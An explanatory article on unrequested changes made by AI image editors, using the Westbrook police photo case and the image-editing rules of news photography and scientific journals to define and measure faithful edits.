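# Unrequested changes in AI image editing: specifying and measuring them with the rules of news, scientific and forensic imaging

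## How an AI editor changes what it was not asked to change

An instruction-based image editor is an AI model that takes an image and a written request, such as "add glasses" or "remove the sign", and returns a changed image. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both include one, and developers can download similar open models. The output often differs from the source image (the picture the user supplied) in places the request never mentioned. For example, the text on a label may turn into gibberish, or a person's skin may look smoother. People worried about altered pictures long before these models existed, and news organisations, scientific journals and forensic bodies wrote rules about which alterations they accept. Those rules can be the starting point for specifying what counts as a faithful edit, and unrequested changes can then be measured against that specification.

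### The Westbrook photograph

A well-documented case comes from the police department of Westbrook, Maine. On 24 June 2025, its officers seized about 61 grams of fentanyl and 23 grams of methamphetamine in a drug bust at a house on Brackett Street, according to Reed, in *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs*. One officer photographed the seized items and wanted the department's patch in the picture to show which agency had made the arrests. The department usually placed a real badge beside such items, as PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025) noted, but this time the officer asked ChatGPT to add the patch. The department posted the result on Facebook at 7 p.m. on Sunday 29 June.

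Hundreds of commenters pointed to malformed lettering and muddled lines. Shortly before 11 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, the department replied that "this is NOT an AI-generated photo" and suggested that the packaging was probably foreign and that its makers might have used AI themselves. Officers had seen gibberish on drug packaging before, which made this explanation more plausible. The Sun Journal reported that the officer then showed the original to Captain Steven Goldberg, and they both noticed the differences. The department deleted both posts and at 12:50 p.m. published the unaltered photograph with an apology. It blamed a "photoshop app", which Goldberg identified as ChatGPT. *Maine police department apologizes for AI-doctored evidence photo* (Patkin, 2025) reported that the department also invited journalists to inspect the physical evidence.

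Goldberg said the department would no longer use AI for social media posts. Two days later, Chief Sean Lally told the Bangor Daily News that the department would stop posting evidence pictures altogether and was updating its social media policy, which was written before AI tools were in common use.

Goldberg said nobody in the department had known that ChatGPT could alter a photograph in this way. When OpenAI launched the image generator in March 2025, it acknowledged that editing one part of an image might unintentionally alter others, according to The Express Tribune's list of known limitations. A user who had dropped a photo into a chat window was unlikely to have read that.

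### From source image to output

The phrase "photoshop app" suggests what the officer expected. In conventional software a patch goes into a photograph as a layer, and the program computes each pixel of the result as

output = α × patch + (1 − α) × source,

where α is the opacity of the layer at that pixel: 1 where the patch is solid, 0 everywhere outside it, and something in between along a soft edge. Where α is 0 the formula returns the source value exactly, whatever the patch looks like. A brush gives the same guarantee, since it writes only to the pixels beneath it. Saving the result as a JPEG may still nudge pixel values slightly, but no package loses its label.

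An instruction-based editor offers no such guarantee. *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the strongest editors are latent diffusion models. These models make pictures by removing noise from a compressed representation of an image instead of working on the pixels. *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) describes a fairly small current example.

1. **Encoding.** The source image passes through the first half of an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and expand it again. Mage-Flow's encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16 and stores 128 numbers per cell. A photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and each cell stands for a block of 256 pixels, with 128 numbers in place of 768 colour values.
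2. **Conditioning.** A language model turns the instruction into another set of numbers. These, together with the source latent, form the material on which the generating network conditions its output.
3. **Generation.** The editor fills a fresh grid with random noise and removes the noise in steps, thirty of them in the standard version of Mage-Flow's editor and four in the fast one. What remains is the latent of a new image.
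4. **Decoding.** The second half of the autoencoder expands that latent into pixels.

The third step decides what happens to the rest of the photograph. *Paint-Anything* (2026), a paper on colour control, sets out the usual mathematics. During training the network receives a mixture of the desired output and noise,

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε,

where z₀ is the latent of the desired output, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Given this mixture, the source latent, the text and the value of t, the network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − z₀, which points from the clean picture towards the noise. A correct prediction is enough to recover the picture, because z_t − t v = z₀. When a real user asks for an edit there is no z₀ to mix in. The editor starts at t = 1, with noise in every cell, and follows the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0.

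The source latent is only an input to the network in this procedure, and no step copies any part of it into the output. If the countertop in the output looks like the one in the source, that is because the network has learned from its training examples to reproduce countertops it receives as input. *Paint-Anything* uses the same training objective for generating a picture from scratch and for editing an existing one, and the two tasks differ only in whether the source latent is attached. Black Forest Labs trained another widely used open editor in a similar way, on a joined sequence of image and instruction tokens, according to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025). An edit is therefore a new picture generated with the old one as a reference, so any pixel can change even when the request concerns one corner.

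Some of the damage comes from compression alone. The autoencoder is not invertible, so encoding and decoding an image loses detail and shifts colours even without an edit. Libman and colleagues put 179 images through 25 such round trips with the autoencoder of an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Between the fifth trip and the twenty-fifth, fidelity to the originals fell by 12.48 decibels, roughly an eighteenfold rise in squared pixel error. Fine lettering suffers because a word on a small package may occupy only a few cells of the latent grid. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) states that retraining only the decoder of Alibaba's Qwen-Image improved its rendering of small text, so the autoencoder was evidently part of the limit. But a single edit involves only one round trip, which might blur the word on a label but is a poor explanation for a missing package.

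The standard training objective for the generating network averages the prediction error over the whole latent and has no separate term for preserving what should stay unchanged. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes unintended changes mainly to this omission. It also explains why forcing the edited latent to differ from the source latent in only a few numbers does not confine the change to a few pixels. The decoder is a large nonlinear network, so a change to even one latent number can spread across the whole image.

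This account fits the open editors, whose developers publish their designs. OpenAI has said less about its own editor. Its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), describes a model trained on images and text together, which can transform uploaded pictures or use them as "visual inspiration", but does not set out the steps. The model may well work differently from the diffusion process described above, but its behaviour looks much the same from outside. A mask marks the edit region, the part of the image that the instruction permits to change, and should keep changes inside it. Yet according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, masked edits with the version sold to developers could affect nearby areas or sometimes regenerate most of the image.

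OpenAI has released several generations of image models since then, but it still does not promise that an edit will leave the rest of a picture unchanged. The December 2026 version of OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes masking as "entirely prompt-based", with the mask as guidance that the model may not follow exactly. For anything that has to stay pixel-identical, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends pasting the approved edit back into the original. This is the layer formula, with the editor's output as the patch.

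### Requested, entailed and unrequested changes

Some requests cannot succeed without changing things they do not mention, so it would be too strict to call every difference between source and output an error. This section uses three terms to distinguish the cases.

- A *requested change* is one that the instruction states.
- An *entailed change* is one that the instruction does not state but that carrying it out properly requires.
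- An *unrequested change*, or side effect of the edit, is any other difference between source and output.

Side effects are the differences between the original and edited images that remain after removing those the user requested and those the request entails. An editor can also leave out something the user asked for. That failure needs its own score, because an editor that returned every photograph unchanged would have no side effects but would be useless. Chen and colleagues use an automated audit that likewise lists missing changes separately from unintended ones, and removes from the second list anything the instruction requested or directly implied.

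The entailed class is the difficult one. One sample prompt in OpenAI's guide is to remove a flower from a man's hand and change nothing else. Nobody could follow this literally, because the flower hides part of the hand and part of the background, and something has to fill the gap. Another sample prompt is to put a dog next to a woman, and a dog in sunlight would look pasted on without a shadow. A reasonable test for an entailed change is whether the requested change would look wrong or physically impossible without it.

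The same kind of change to the same pixels, even far from the edit, can be intended or unintended depending on the request. Chen and colleagues give the example of existing editors shifting the lighting of the entire scene when told to "remove the sign". They rightly count the shift as unintended, since an ordinary sign does not light a street. If the instruction were to switch on a lamp in a dark room, however, new light on the far wall would be a necessary part of the edit.

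The Westbrook photograph is easier to classify than most because the request was so small. Press accounts describe it only as adding the department's badge or patch. If the officer also asked ChatGPT to clean the picture up, some of the differences would belong in another class. The Bangor Daily News compared the two versions and found that in the second the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" were unreadable, some packages were smaller and other pieces of evidence were missing. The Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust* quotes Goldberg, who mentioned redone lettering, lost "cookie cutter packaging", and changes to a spoon and a case. The Daily Dot's *Maine police department caught using AI to doctor "drug bust" photo* also reports that stickers and a rubber band were missing, and that the new badge appeared on the wall.

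| Difference | Class | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Department badge on the wall | Requested | Which agency made the arrests |
| Wall hidden behind the badge, and any shadow or soft edge around it | Entailed | Nothing about the evidence |
| "Diablo" and "Suboxone" unreadable | Unrequested | What the packages appear to contain |
| Packages smaller, other items missing | Unrequested | How much the police appear to have seized |
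| Stickers and rubber band missing, spoon and case altered | Unrequested | Details that identify particular objects |
| Unnatural sheen, hazy edges | Unrequested | The look of the photograph |

The entailed row is a reconstruction of what adding a badge to a wall would require, because the press accounts don't mention any such changes. The only debatable item in the last four rows is the Sun Journal's report that some objects had been "obscured or removed entirely". If the badge covered an object, the loss would follow from where the editor placed the badge, but the placement would still be hard to justify if there was enough bare wall. Everything else in those rows is a side effect under any reading of the request.

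This was not an isolated case. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor beautifying a person and moving an elephant without instructions to do either. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks*, a study of 83,000 requests posted on Reddit between 2013 and 2025, gives a better idea of how common the problem was. By human ratings, the best AI editors of the time, including GPT-4o, could fulfil only about a third of the requests. They frequently added touch-ups nobody had asked for, and they did better on open-ended creative jobs than on plain, precise ones, which would include adding a badge to a photograph.

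### Three professions with the same problem

The three classes do not measure how much a side effect matters. Because the editor regenerates the whole image, a large share of the pixels will differ at least slightly from the source. Even a no-op edit, which instructs the editor to change nothing, alters the picture a little. Nearly all of these differences are unrequested, and a simple count would give a faint shift in the grey of a countertop the same weight as a missing packet of drugs.

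The Westbrook picture was meant to show the public what officers had found in a house. A slightly different grey doesn't interfere with that purpose, but an unreadable "Suboxone" does. A specification of faithful editing therefore needs criteria for which changes alter what a picture is evidence of, and computer vision is an unlikely place to find them. News photographers, scientific journals and forensic examiners have each had to work them out, for pictures that readers take as a record of an event, that researchers offer as data, or that a court may weigh as evidence. They did so in response to real disputes, and for people who had ordinary reasons to process their images and could not leave every pixel as the camera recorded it.

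Professional rules fit AI editing imperfectly because they were written for people who know what they are doing to a picture, and the Westbrook officer did not know. The photograph would have been acceptable under any rule that prohibits only intentional deception, since by the department's account no one meant to alter the evidence. Rules about how a published version may differ from the original apply much better to AI editing, because anyone who has both files can check for violations without knowing what the user intended.

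## What news photography rules forbid and allow

The main rules of digital news photography date from around 1990, when newsrooms were replacing the chemical darkroom with computers. The Associated Press (AP), an international news agency, made the change in 1990. Its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, sent the staff a policy memo, which appears in Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?* He wrote that the questions might be new but the answers "all come from old values". He limited retouching to normal scratches and dust spots, asked for minimal colour adjustment, and required captions to mention any abnormal colour.

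In practice, the old values were those of the darkroom, where printers had always cropped pictures, lightened one area of a print (dodging) or darkened it (burning), and painted out dust. *The Integrity of the Image* (2014), a review of written newsroom policies from several countries, found a consensus among media organisations to accept the traditional darkroom techniques and prohibit digitally adding or removing elements.

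### The main codes

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), a professional body for American photojournalists, approved a statement of principle on digital manipulation in November 1990 and revised it in July 1991, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. The text, available in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, forbids altering the content of a photograph in a way that deceives the public. A stricter rule in the same text makes altering editorial content "in any degree" a breach of ethics. A photographer who erases a stray lamp post has broken the stricter rule but could argue that they haven't broken the other, since few readers would feel deceived.

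The NPPA's current code, which entrants to its Best of Photojournalism contest must follow, prohibits manipulating images "in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". The word "can" means that an edit may break the rule whatever the photographer's motives, and even if it fooled no one. The code's clause against altering events while photographing them includes the word "intentionally", but the clause on editing does not. A misleading change that the photographer didn't notice would therefore still break the editing rule.

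AP publishes its current photography rules in *Telling the Story*. Garry Hershorn, a photo editor at Reuters, told NPR in 2006 that the agency's rule let photographers correct a picture's appearance, such as a purple skin tone, but never its content. Update or Die's *How news agencies decide if a photo is 'overly edited'* (2024) reports that Agence France-Presse (AFP) forbids its staff to stage, manipulate or edit pictures in ways that give a false or misleading impression of events.

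World Press Photo, which runs an annual photojournalism contest, has the most detailed rules. Photo agencies often align with its principles, according to The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited*. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* sets out the 2026 version of the rules.

| Rules | Never allowed | Allowed within limits | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
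| NPPA code and contest | Adding, moving or removing people or objects; extending the canvas | Normal toning, colour correction, removal of dust | Can the edit mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects? |
| AP | Altering any element; removing red-eye; blurring a background | Cropping, dodging and burning, greyscale, normal toning, removal of dust and scratches | Is the adjustment the minimum needed for accurate reproduction? |
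| Reuters, as Hershorn put it | Adding or taking away information | Correcting the picture's appearance | Does the edit change content? |
| World Press Photo | Adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects | Cropping out extraneous details, colour changes, greyscale, removal of dust and scratches | Did content change? If only tone or colour did, does the jury find the change significant? |

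The organisations disagree about some minor corrections, such as removing red-eye. Getty Images permits it, according to Update or Die, but AP forbids it. The camera's flash causes red-eye, so removing it arguably brings the picture closer to what an onlooker saw. However, AP's stricter rule means its editors don't have to decide which repairs to a face are harmless.

### Content and tone

All of these rules depend on a distinction between two kinds of change. A *content change* affects what the image shows: people, objects, text, positions or identity. A *tonal adjustment* affects brightness, contrast or colour without changing what the image shows.

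World Press Photo treats changes to content as an almost yes-or-no matter and changes to tone as a matter of degree. Its organisers exclude an entry themselves if they find that someone added, moved or removed something. If they find a strong change of colour or density, they ask the jury to decide whether it is significant.

World Press Photo treats even small edits as changes to content. Its examples of forbidden removals include small objects, marks on a person's body, spots of reflected light, and shadows. Its examples of forbidden additions include painting in details of an object, enlarging a body or costume, and copying material along a border to allow a neater crop. By this standard, an AI editor that smooths a scar out of a portrait has changed its content, even if the sitter otherwise looks the same.

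When a user asks an AI editor to remove an object, removing its shadow is an entailed change. News photographers never have to decide whether to remove the shadow, because news rules forbid removing the object.

Tonal adjustment is harder to pin down, and a little arithmetic shows why. Image files commonly store brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A simple tonal adjustment applies one function, a curve, to every pixel:

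output = f(source).

Suppose a man in a dark coat stands in front of a dark door. The coat has a brightness of about 12 and the door about 30. A moderate darkening curve, f(v) = 255 × (v/255)^1.2, turns these into 7 and 20. The coat still stands out from the door, and someone who knew the curve could more or less undo it. A harsher adjustment might set every value at or below 40 to 0. The coat and the door would then be the same black, and brightening the image later could not make the man visible again.

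The editor in the second case only moved a slider, but the effect is the same as removing a person. World Press Photo therefore prohibits changes in density, contrast, colour or saturation that significantly alter content by obscuring or eliminating information. AP bars photographers from eliminating a background "by burning down or by aggressive toning".

An edit can also mislead without removing information. Turning a grey sky blue may leave every cloud visible, but the picture then shows different weather. The NPPA contest gives this as an example of manipulation, and World Press Photo has a separate rule against processed colours that diverge from the original ones. Photographers may still correct a wrong white balance, the camera setting that compensates for the colour of the light. This correction can shift every colour in the file, but it brings the colours closer to those in the scene.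 Colour edits are therefore judged against the scene as well as the file, which is why AP describes its permitted adjustments as ones that "restore the authentic nature of the photograph".

### AI tools on the border

In August 2023, AP extended its existing ban on altering elements of photographs to generative AI, which its staff may not use to add or subtract elements (quoted in Poynter, 2023). AP has since updated its wider guidance on AI, which still makes individual journalists responsible for accuracy (*AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*).

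World Press Photo goes further and names kinds of software:

- **Barred outright:** synthetic or artificially generated images, generative fill (which has a model invent the contents of a selected area), and all AI-powered enlarging tools. The two examples of enlarging tools are Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI.
- **Allowed to a limited extent:** noise reduction, automatic adjustment of levels, colour and contrast, and object selection for local adjustments. The organisers and the jury decide how much is too much.

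The permitted tools must not change the image significantly as a whole, introduce new information, or remove information that the camera captured.

Enlargement is barred because it requires the software to supply pixels that the source doesn't contain. Doubling a picture's width and height, for example, gives four pixels for every original one, so three quarters of them are new. Older methods fill these in by averaging the neighbouring pixels, which looks soft but adds no detail. An AI upscaler has learned from other pictures what sharp detail usually looks like, and it draws something plausible. This hardly matters in a patch of grass, but in a blurred number plate or a distant face the added detail may be wrong and still look as sharp as the parts that are right.

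Noise reduction raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Noise is the random speckle that cameras produce in poor light, and a denoising program estimates what each pixel would have been without it. The surrounding pixels are enough for this estimate when the speckle is light. When it is heavy, the program must either smooth the area, which can erase skin texture or small lettering, or guess at the detail underneath. World Press Photo lists denoising as permitted and sets no numerical limit, but heavy denoising can still break the contest's conditions because smoothing removes information and guessing adds it.

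Some photographers outside news allow different edits. CAPA's *AI Summary* (2026), a list of tools from a Canadian photographic society, sorts software by whether it adds synthetic pixels. It classes AI upscaling, face restoration and even a program's skin and body tools as safe, and flags generative erasing and expanding. In a club competition, it matters less whether a restored face belongs to the right person. But the disagreement over upscaling suggests that "adding synthetic pixels" is a poor dividing line, since an upscaler also makes new pixels.

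Relighting is also hard to classify. The November 2026 version of Photoshop lets users add up to three light sources to a finished picture, according to Adobe (2026). Adding a light that was not in the room invents a fact about the scene, so it would be difficult to defend as a tonal adjustment under news rules, especially if it hid a shadow or created a highlight, both of which World Press Photo treats as content. However, the tool appears to alter only brightness and colour, and CAPA lists a similar tool in another program as safe.

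### Deliberate alterations

The best-known test of the Reuters rule came in August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah. Reuters distributed a picture by the freelance photographer Adnan Hajj in which the smoke over Beirut was thicker and darker than in the original. A second picture showed an Israeli jet releasing three flares, where the original had one. NPR reported that Reuters withdrew all of Hajj's photographs from its database and stopped accepting new ones.

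The flares are a simple content change. The smoke is a less clear case. Part of the difference was in how dark it looked, but its amount had also changed, which altered what the picture showed about the damage to a city. Hershorn thought Hajj had only wanted to make a better picture, not to make the attack look worse, but this did not affect the outcome. The agency's own checks had also failed, since an editor looked at the smoke picture, coded it and sent it to clients.

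Most offences are less dramatic. Allan Detrich, a photographer at the Toledo Blade in Ohio, submitted nearly 80 doctored images in 14 weeks before resigning in April 2007, according to iMediaEthics. He added a basketball to one picture, but many of his edits only tidied the background, for example by removing a pair of legs. AP cut ties with Narciso Contreras, who had shared in a Pulitzer Prize, over a single picture of a Syrian rebel fighter. He had removed a colleague's video camera from a corner of the picture, J-Source reported.

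Readers learn little about a rebel fighter from a video camera in the corner of the picture, although they do learn that other journalists were present. AP's strictness makes more sense as a way to protect trust in the whole archive. If photographers could remove whatever they considered unimportant, clients would have to trust their judgement for every picture. A flat prohibition lets clients assume that what is in the frame was there. An AI editor that silently removes "unimportant" objects takes away that assurance, and its judgement is harder to question than a photographer's.

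AI editors have also made deliberate changes easier. In January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong over the disruption of a church service in St Paul, Minnesota, and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem published a photograph of the arrest. About half an hour later the White House posted a version that changed Levy Armstrong's facial expression, according to PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026). According to the EFF, a digital rights group, The New York Times produced pictures almost identical to the White House's by asking the AI systems Gemini and Grok to alter the original.

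The NPPA condemned the altered picture. An expression is content under any of these codes, and changing it misrepresents the subject. But if someone asks an AI editor for a different expression and it changes nothing else, it has made no unrequested change. News rules restrict the person giving the instruction as well as the tool, so an edit can follow the instruction exactly and still be unacceptable in a news picture.

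### Changes that a tool introduced

In January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News showed a photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, during a report on duck hunting. In the broadcast version, Purcell's breasts were larger than in the original and her dress had become a top and skirt that exposed her midriff. Nine's Melbourne news director, Hugh Nailon, apologised and said that staff had resized the picture and that automation in Photoshop had created an image unlike the original. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that such changes would have required human intervention and approval.

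Both statements could be true. A designer might have used a generative tool to make the picture fit the screen and approved the result without comparing it with the original. Adobe could fairly call this approval, and Nine could fairly say that nobody had set out to alter Purcell's body. If so, the case resembles the one in Westbrook, where the police also published a picture without checking it against the source. This explanation would not excuse the broadcast picture under the NPPA's editing clause, because the picture misrepresented its subject either way. It does affect the remedy, because dismissing a dishonest photographer removes the cause of the problem, whereas a newsroom with an unreliable tool must check every output.

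In November 2026, The New York Times told freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0.0 and later updates) on its assignments for the time being. The email came from Meaghan Looram, the paper's director of photography, and Josh Haner, a deputy in the photo department, according to *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026). They warned that some features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can leave metadata identifying a photograph as AI-generated. The email named no feature, and nobody has pointed to a Times photograph that the software altered or mislabelled, so the ban is a precaution and not evidence that Photoshop 2027 makes unrequested changes to news pictures.

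The Times already prohibited generative AI on news photographs, but photographers can follow that rule only if they know when a tool is using generative AI. Brinsa gives the example of Photoshop's Remove tool, which since October 2024 has had three modes: generative AI on, generative AI off, and an automatic mode that chooses whether to use it for each area. A photographer removing sensor dust, which every detailed code allows, could use a generative model without realising it. World Press Photo permits dust removal, but it would then have grounds to disqualify the picture because of the tool used.

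The labels give little information about how a picture was changed. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) reports that Adobe attaches one automatically when someone uses a qualifying generative tool, and that users cannot switch it off. The label may record which model the software used and whether the model generated the whole image or modified an existing one, but it does not show whether the edit removed a person or only a speck of dust. A missing label does not prove that a picture is faithful either, since Detrich and Hajj altered their pictures without generative AI.

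Brinsa defends the Times's decision on the grounds that a version number is easy to check. The rule is still crude, because it excludes harmless edits made in the new version, while generative tools in the older version may write labels too. Adobe lists a Quick Compare view among the barred release's features, which puts the current edit beside the original. A photographer who used it might spot a missing object whatever tool had removed it, although small changes to lettering or a face could still escape notice.

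### The objection that no photograph is neutral

All of these rules are based on the assumption that an unedited photograph has something worth protecting. An old objection is that photographs are already selective, because the photographer chooses where to stand, when to press the shutter and what to leave outside the frame, and any of those choices can mislead. Exposure is also a choice. A photographer who underexposes a street until the background turns black has an unedited file, while a colleague who darkens the same background afterwards breaks AP's rule, even though the two published pictures might look identical. Allowing cropping seems just as inconsistent, because a crop can remove a bystander as completely as retouching can.

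The usual reply is that the rules protect the record of what was in front of the camera within the frame, which is a narrower aim than neutrality. *Prestigious photo contest answers what is a photo* (Weatherbed, 2026) quotes a similar definition of a photograph as "a record of a physical moment". A crop shows less of that moment, but everything left in the picture was there. Retouching the bystander out fills the gap with wall that the camera never recorded. Readers know that a photograph has edges and can ask what lay beyond them, but nothing prompts them to ask about a person whom someone has painted over.

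The reply works well for cropping but less well for exposure, where information can be missing from the camera's file for reasons no reader can see. The profession still recognises that selection can do harm, since a picture can satisfy every rule on editing and be unfair. The NPPA's code separately tells photographers to provide context, avoid stereotypes and recognise their own biases, and it warns them against staged events.

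Even the camera's own file is partly an estimate. Most digital sensors measure only one of three colours at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. The codes therefore require an agreed starting point, even if it has already been processed. In the NPPA's contest, judges who suspect manipulation can demand the image "as recorded by the camera" and compare the entry with it. The source image can serve as the starting point for judging an AI edit. It already reflects the photographer's choices of framing and exposure, but even if those choices were slanted, they do not excuse an editor that adds or removes something afterwards.

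## What scientific journals require of images

Journal editors also compare a published picture with the instrument's original file, but they care about some differences that a news editor would ignore. This is because readers of a research paper may measure a picture as well as look at it, and a conclusion can depend on one grey patch being darker than the next. The best-known rules are the *Journal of Cell Biology* (JCB) rules, developed in 2002 by the journal's publisher, Rockefeller University Press. Many other journals now use them, according to *Digital Images and Misconduct*, a chapter of the Council of Science Editors' guidance for editors.

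Many standard examples involve western blots, which test for a particular protein. The laboratory separates the proteins in each sample by size along a lane of gel, transfers them to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest. The resulting image shows lanes with bands. A band's position indicates the protein's size, and its intensity indicates roughly how much of the protein the sample contained.

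### The JCB guideline

Under the first clause, authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature within an image. This covers content changes, such as deleting a band or copying one into an empty lane. It also covers darkening a single existing band, because the tone of a band on a blot is the data, even though the news definition would class the change as a tonal adjustment.

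The clause protects even a background band that the author believes to be irrelevant. Antibodies often stick weakly to proteins other than the intended one, and the resulting extra band can look like dirt on the picture. The author may be right that it means nothing, but it could also be an unexpected form of the protein, or a sign that the protein interacts with another. A scientist who works on that question might recognise it, but only if the band stays in the image. AMED's *Restrictions on Image Manipulation* (2019), training material from Japan's medical research funding agency, warns that erasing background may also erase a significant reaction that the author overlooked.

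The next clause allows authors to adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance if they apply the adjustment to the whole image and lose no information. An example shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose brighter pixels mean more signal, and a scan has pixel values of 40 in the background, 48 in a faint band and 100 in a strong band. The faint band is 8 above the background and the strong band is 60 above it, so the strong band has 7.5 times as much signal.

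An author who applies 1.2x + 10 to every pixel gets 58, 67.6 and 130. The three values remain distinct, and the ratio between the bands is still 7.5 because subtracting the background removes the added 10 and the factor of 1.2 multiplies both bands equally.

Applying 2x − 100 to the whole image breaks the rule, even though this function is also a straight line. It gives −20, −4 and 100, but an image file cannot store negative brightness, so the software clips the first two values to 0. The faint band becomes the same black as the background, and no later adjustment can separate them.

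The opposite error is to keep all the information but adjust only part of the picture. If the author brightens only the strong band, from 100 to 130, the three values are still distinct, but the strong band appears to have 11.25 times as much signal as the faint one. Readers could not tell from the figure that the true ratio was 7.5.

Rockefeller University Press' *Editorial Policies* now also prohibit adjustments that enhance, erase or misrepresent information in the original, "including the background". A completely blank background is a warning sign because the adjustment that removed it may also have removed faint bands. AMED advises authors to leave a little of the background colour visible in a gel image. It also extends the whole-image condition to pictures that readers will compare. Brightening the picture of a treated sample but not that of its control would be fraudulent, even if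 the author brightened the whole picture evenly.

### Nonlinear adjustments

A linear adjustment has a straight-line graph, like the two functions above. Gamma correction is the most common nonlinear one, and has the form

output = 255 × (x/255)^γ,

where x is the original brightness and γ is a number that the user chooses. Values of γ below 1 brighten the image, with a proportionally larger effect on dark pixels than on light ones. The curve that darkened the man's coat in the news example was a gamma correction with γ = 1.2. With γ = 0.5, the three values on the blot become about 101, 110.6 and 159.7. Nothing has disappeared, and the author has used the same function everywhere, but the ratio has fallen from 7.5 to about 6.1.

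| Adjustment | Background | Faint band | Strong band | Ratio of signals above background | Under the JCB guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 48 | 100 | 7.5 | Acceptable |
| 1.2x + 10, whole image | 58 | 67.6 | 130 | 7.5 | Acceptable |
| Gamma of 0.5, whole image | 101 | 110.6 | 159.7 | 6.1 | Acceptable if disclosed |
| 2x − 100, whole image, clipped at 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | None: faint band lost | Violation |
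| Strong band raised by 30 | 40 | 48 | 130 | 11.25 | Violation |

JCB requires authors to disclose nonlinear adjustments, such as gamma correction, in the figure legend or methods section. A reader who knows γ can reverse the correction, apart from small rounding errors.

Other scientific bodies have set different rules. In 2003 the Microscopy Society of America classed gamma correction as generally acceptable and said authors did not need to report it. The disagreement makes some sense, because a microscopist showing where a protein sits inside a cell may need only its position, whereas a reader of a blot may need the ratio of two bands. A committee of the US National Academies later could not agree on detailed image rules. Its co-chair, Phillip Sharp, said that whenever one member made a proposal, another objected that it would not work in their field.

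### Joins and added pixels

Authors sometimes leave out irrelevant gel lanes or place pieces of different gels side by side. JCB allows this if dividing lines show where the pieces meet and the legend explains the grouping. Without a line, readers would assume that neighbouring lanes came from the same gel and exposure, and that their bands could therefore be compared. The Council of Science Editors also considers it a violation to splice several microscope fields into what looks like one. Both rules forbid the invisible joins that most photo editing aims for.

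Under the guidance that accompanies the JCB rules, authors also should not enlarge an image by adding pixels, because readers could mistake the invented values for measurements. Shrinking an image is acceptable because it averages values that the instrument recorded. World Press Photo's ban on enlargement names AI-powered tools, but the scientific objection applies equally to older methods.

### How often authors broke the rules

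JCB began screening the figures in accepted papers in 2002. Mike Rossner, a former managing editor of the journal, described the results in a 2006 article that AMED summarises. About 25% of accepted manuscripts had at least one figure that violated the guidelines without affecting the interpretation of the data. In about 1%, the manipulation distorted the interpretation, and the journal revoked its acceptance. Most cases ended when the authors provided their originals, according to *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006).

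These papers had already passed peer review. Rossner explains in *How to Guard Against Image Fraud* that peer reviewers decide whether the data in a manuscript support its conclusions. He thought editors themselves should check separately whether a figure accurately represents the original data.

These numbers come from one journal and from people using ordinary software, so we can't use them to predict how often an AI editor would spoil a figure. They do suggest that most rule-breaking edits leave the conclusion intact. The Council of Science Editors calls a violation *inappropriate manipulation* if it does not affect the interpretation of the data, and *fraudulent manipulation* if it does. Authors normally just remake a figure that was inappropriately manipulated. If the manipulation was fraudulent, JCB revokes the paper's acceptance once its managing editor and three academic editors agree.

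The word "fraudulent" is misleading because the legal criterion of intent was deliberately left out of the definition. If an AI editor deleted a band without the author noticing, and the loss changed the paper's conclusion, the edit would meet the definition of fraudulent manipulation, although few people would call the author a fraud.

Editors dealt with unintended changes to images well before AI tools arrived. The Council's chapter suggests telling authors that suspicious patterns often arise when an image is moved from one program to another, for example from PowerPoint to Photoshop. It therefore recommends that editors ask for the original data before they accuse anyone.

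### What journals allow AI tools to do

Suppose a researcher asks an AI editor only to brighten a blot, a permitted adjustment. Conventional software would apply one function to every pixel. Because an instruction-based editor regenerates the picture, two pixels that both had a value of 48 may end up with different values, and the researcher has no formula to disclose in the legend. The output might be accurate, but the researcher could not know without comparing it with the source image.

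Major journals do not agree on how to handle such tools. Elsevier, which owns Cell Press, clarified its image rules in August 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). *Cell AI Policy*, a summary on the commercial site Manusights, describes similar rules for the Cell journals. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sets out its general position in *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. The *Science* journals revised their policy in November 2023, according to slides from their publisher, AAAS. Manusights' *Science Advances AI Policy* gives the more detailed rules that these journals share.

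| Journal | AI and research images | AI and illustrations |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* (publisher's guidance) | No direct generation or manipulation of experimental images without the publisher's explicit approval | Generative images generally barred, with a few exceptions |
| *Science* | No AI-generated images without the editors' permission; authors may edit or format visualisations of research data if they declare it | Barred without the editors' permission |
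| Cell Press | No creating or altering research or data images | Explanatory images allowed with disclosure |
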